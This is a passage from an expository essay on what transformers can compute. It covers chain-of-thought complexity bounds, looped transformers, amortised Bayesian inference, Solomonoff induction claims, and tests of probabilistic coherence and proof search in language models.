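A model can get around this by writing down intermediate results, its "chain of thought", and reading them back. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this adds. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ is the class of problems a transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens, then

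$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

where $\mathsf{TIME}$ refers to the steps of a Turing machine and the tilde ignores logarithmic factors. So $t$ tokens are enough for $t$ steps of an ordinary program, and can't replace many more than $t^2 + n^2$ of them.

| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
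|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | Any task that needs a fixed, finite memory, such as the cup game |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

The transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one token per step, which records what the machine wrote and which way its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there.

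Attention computes averages, so it gives the sum of the moves divided by the number of steps. Position 3 therefore appears as 0.3 after ten steps and as 0.5 after six. Merrill and Sabharwal pair this number with the average of a single 1 over the same steps, which is 0.1 after ten steps and 0.167 after six. Both pairs are in the ratio 3 to 1, so rescaling them to the same vector length makes them identical, and attention can then match them.

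The proof that written steps are sufficient uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports a newer result that transformers with the usual softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many tokens they write. The limits on a single pass depend on TC⁰ being smaller than P, which nobody has proved. But if the numbers in the network have a fixed number of bits, a single pass provably can't take a majority vote over inputs of every length.

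Experimental results match the theory on tasks like the cup game. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) found that written steps greatly improved accuracy at combining permutations, repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating circuits. The gains were largest for transformers with few layers.

A model can also take the extra steps without writing text, by running the same layers repeatedly on its internal numbers. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can in the same number of iterations, and strictly more when both are limited to about $\log n$ iterations.

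Written steps make inference possible on chains and other networks of low treewidth, but search remains hard. Fixed transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, so if P ≠ NP, they can't always find the best of exponentially many options. Even at one token per combination, a model with 100,000 tokens could check every combination of only 16 yes-or-no decisions. With more decisions, it has to rely on its training to choose which combinations to consider. If the designer can prepare a different transformer for each input length, the limit rises to P/poly, the class of problems that are tractable with polynomial advice. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) cites a proof that two layers and polynomially many written steps are enough to solve every problem in this class.

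### Learning to predict as Bayes' rule would

Training can also replace inference. The designer draws a state $x$ and evidence $e$ from a probability model, shows the network only $e$, and adjusts the weights to reduce $-\ln q(x \mid e)$, where $q(x \mid e)$ is the probability that the network gives to the true state. The average of this loss is

$$H + \sum_e P(e)\, D(e).$$

$H$ is the same for every network. $D(e)$ measures how far the network's answer to $e$ is from the one Bayes' rule gives, and it is zero only if the two answers agree. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore updates correctly on all evidence that can occur.

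This works because sampling from a Bayesian network is easy even when updating is hard. In the orchard example, 100,000 simulated orchards include about 27,100 with yellow leaves, and 9,100 of these have blight. A neural network trained on the simulations has the lowest loss if it gives blight a probability of 34 per cent when the leaves are yellow, and nobody has to apply Bayes' rule to train it. Researchers call the method amortised inference because the computation used in training is spread over all the later questions.

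The trained network is weak on unlikely evidence. Suppose some evidence has a prior probability of one in a million, and the network answers 50 per cent where the right answer is 1 per cent. This mistake adds only about 0.0000006 to the average loss, so training does almost nothing to correct it. The problem is worse for the encoded formulas, because satisfying assignments can be so rare that the samples will almost certainly never include one, as with likelihood weighting. The designer could instead pick an assignment first and build formulas around it, but then the network learns about the formulas that this method tends to produce.

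In 2025 Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested language models as assistants that had to infer a user's preferences from a series of choices. The models didn't update as Bayes' rule requires. After being trained to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions, they did much better, including on other recommendation tasks, so they had learned more than a table of answers. But these tasks are small enough for exact inference, so the experiment doesn't test whether such training works where exact inference is infeasible.

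Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that a language model's next-token predictions approximate Solomonoff's. They use the model to compress text, so text it predicts well has a short code. They then treat each code as a program for a universal machine that has the trained model built in. Adding up the weights of these programs gives a lower bound on Solomonoff's prior, and training raises the bound by shortening the codes.

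The lower bound is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A prediction is a ratio of two values of the prior, and lower bounds on two numbers don't determine their ratio. The derivation would also work for a useless predictor that always gives each possible next bit a probability of one half, since the same construction recovers that predictor's own probabilities. Wan and Mei's experiments tested which examples to show a model before asking it to classify text, not whether the conclusion holds. Examples on which the model was less confident helped more, particularly for smaller models.

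Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues had trained networks for the purpose more directly in 2024, using the output of randomly generated programs, and found that the networks learned prediction strategies that carried over to other kinds of sequence. But no network can match Solomonoff induction on every computable sequence. For any network, there is a computable sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the network gives the lower probability. On that sequence, the squared error in the network's probability of a 1 is at least 1/4 at every bit, while Solomonoff induction's squared errors have a finite total. That total is at most about 0.35 for each bit of the program that generates the sequence, and this program contains the whole network. For a network with $10^{12}$ bits of weights, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that Solomonoff induction has the lower total error until about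 1.4 trillion bits into the sequence.

### Coherence and search in trained models

A tester can check whether a model's probabilities are coherent from its answers alone, by asking separately for the probabilities of rain, of wind, of both and of at least one, and seeing whether the four answers are consistent. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models often failed tests of this kind, with systematic errors similar to people's. Those models are several generations old, so the result is poor evidence about current ones.

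Passing such tests doesn't require much computation. A program could pick one truth assignment, evaluate every formula under it, and answer 1 or 0. Its answers would be perfectly coherent but would leave no room for uncertainty. Coherence is harder to achieve if a network must also give every satisfiable formula a probability above zero. A network that did both would answer zero exactly when a formula is unsatisfiable, and a small network can't do that for every formula if NP problems stay hard with advice. Under that assumption, a small trained network that gives every satisfiable formula a probability above zero will be incoherent somewhere, though possibly only on formulas that nobody asks about.

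A policy can also plan well under uncertainty without computing probabilities. The best plan for the tiger problem, for example, needs only three memory states (one more signal from the left, an equal number from each side, or one more from the right). Training can find such shortcuts, if they exist, in problems where no designer would think of them.

Mathematics provides the most striking evidence that trained models can search well. Finding a proof of limited length is NP-complete in general. In 2022 Lance Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of a research paper's informal proofs and verifying them, but by November 2026, as Computational Complexity acknowledges, models were finding the proofs themselves. Fortnow now asks what P = NP would let anyone do that they can't already do by other means, and the only example he offers is breaking codes. Cryptographers choose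 keys at random so that the resulting problems have no pattern for an attacker to learn.
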